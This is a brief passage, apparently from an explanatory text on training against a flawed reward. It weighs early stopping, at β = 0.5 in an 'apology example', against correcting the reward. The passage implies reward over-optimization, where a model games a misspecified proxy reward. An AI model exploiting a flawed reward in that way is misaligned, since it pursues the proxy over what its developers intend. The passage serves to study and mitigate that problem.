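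Another option is to keep the old reward and stop training sooner. In the apology example, training on the uncorrected reward and stopping at β = 0.5 produces a model with a higher true reward than the untrained one. If early stopping does as well as the corrected reward in the unseen situations, the engineer can avoid collecting labels and maintaining the correction.
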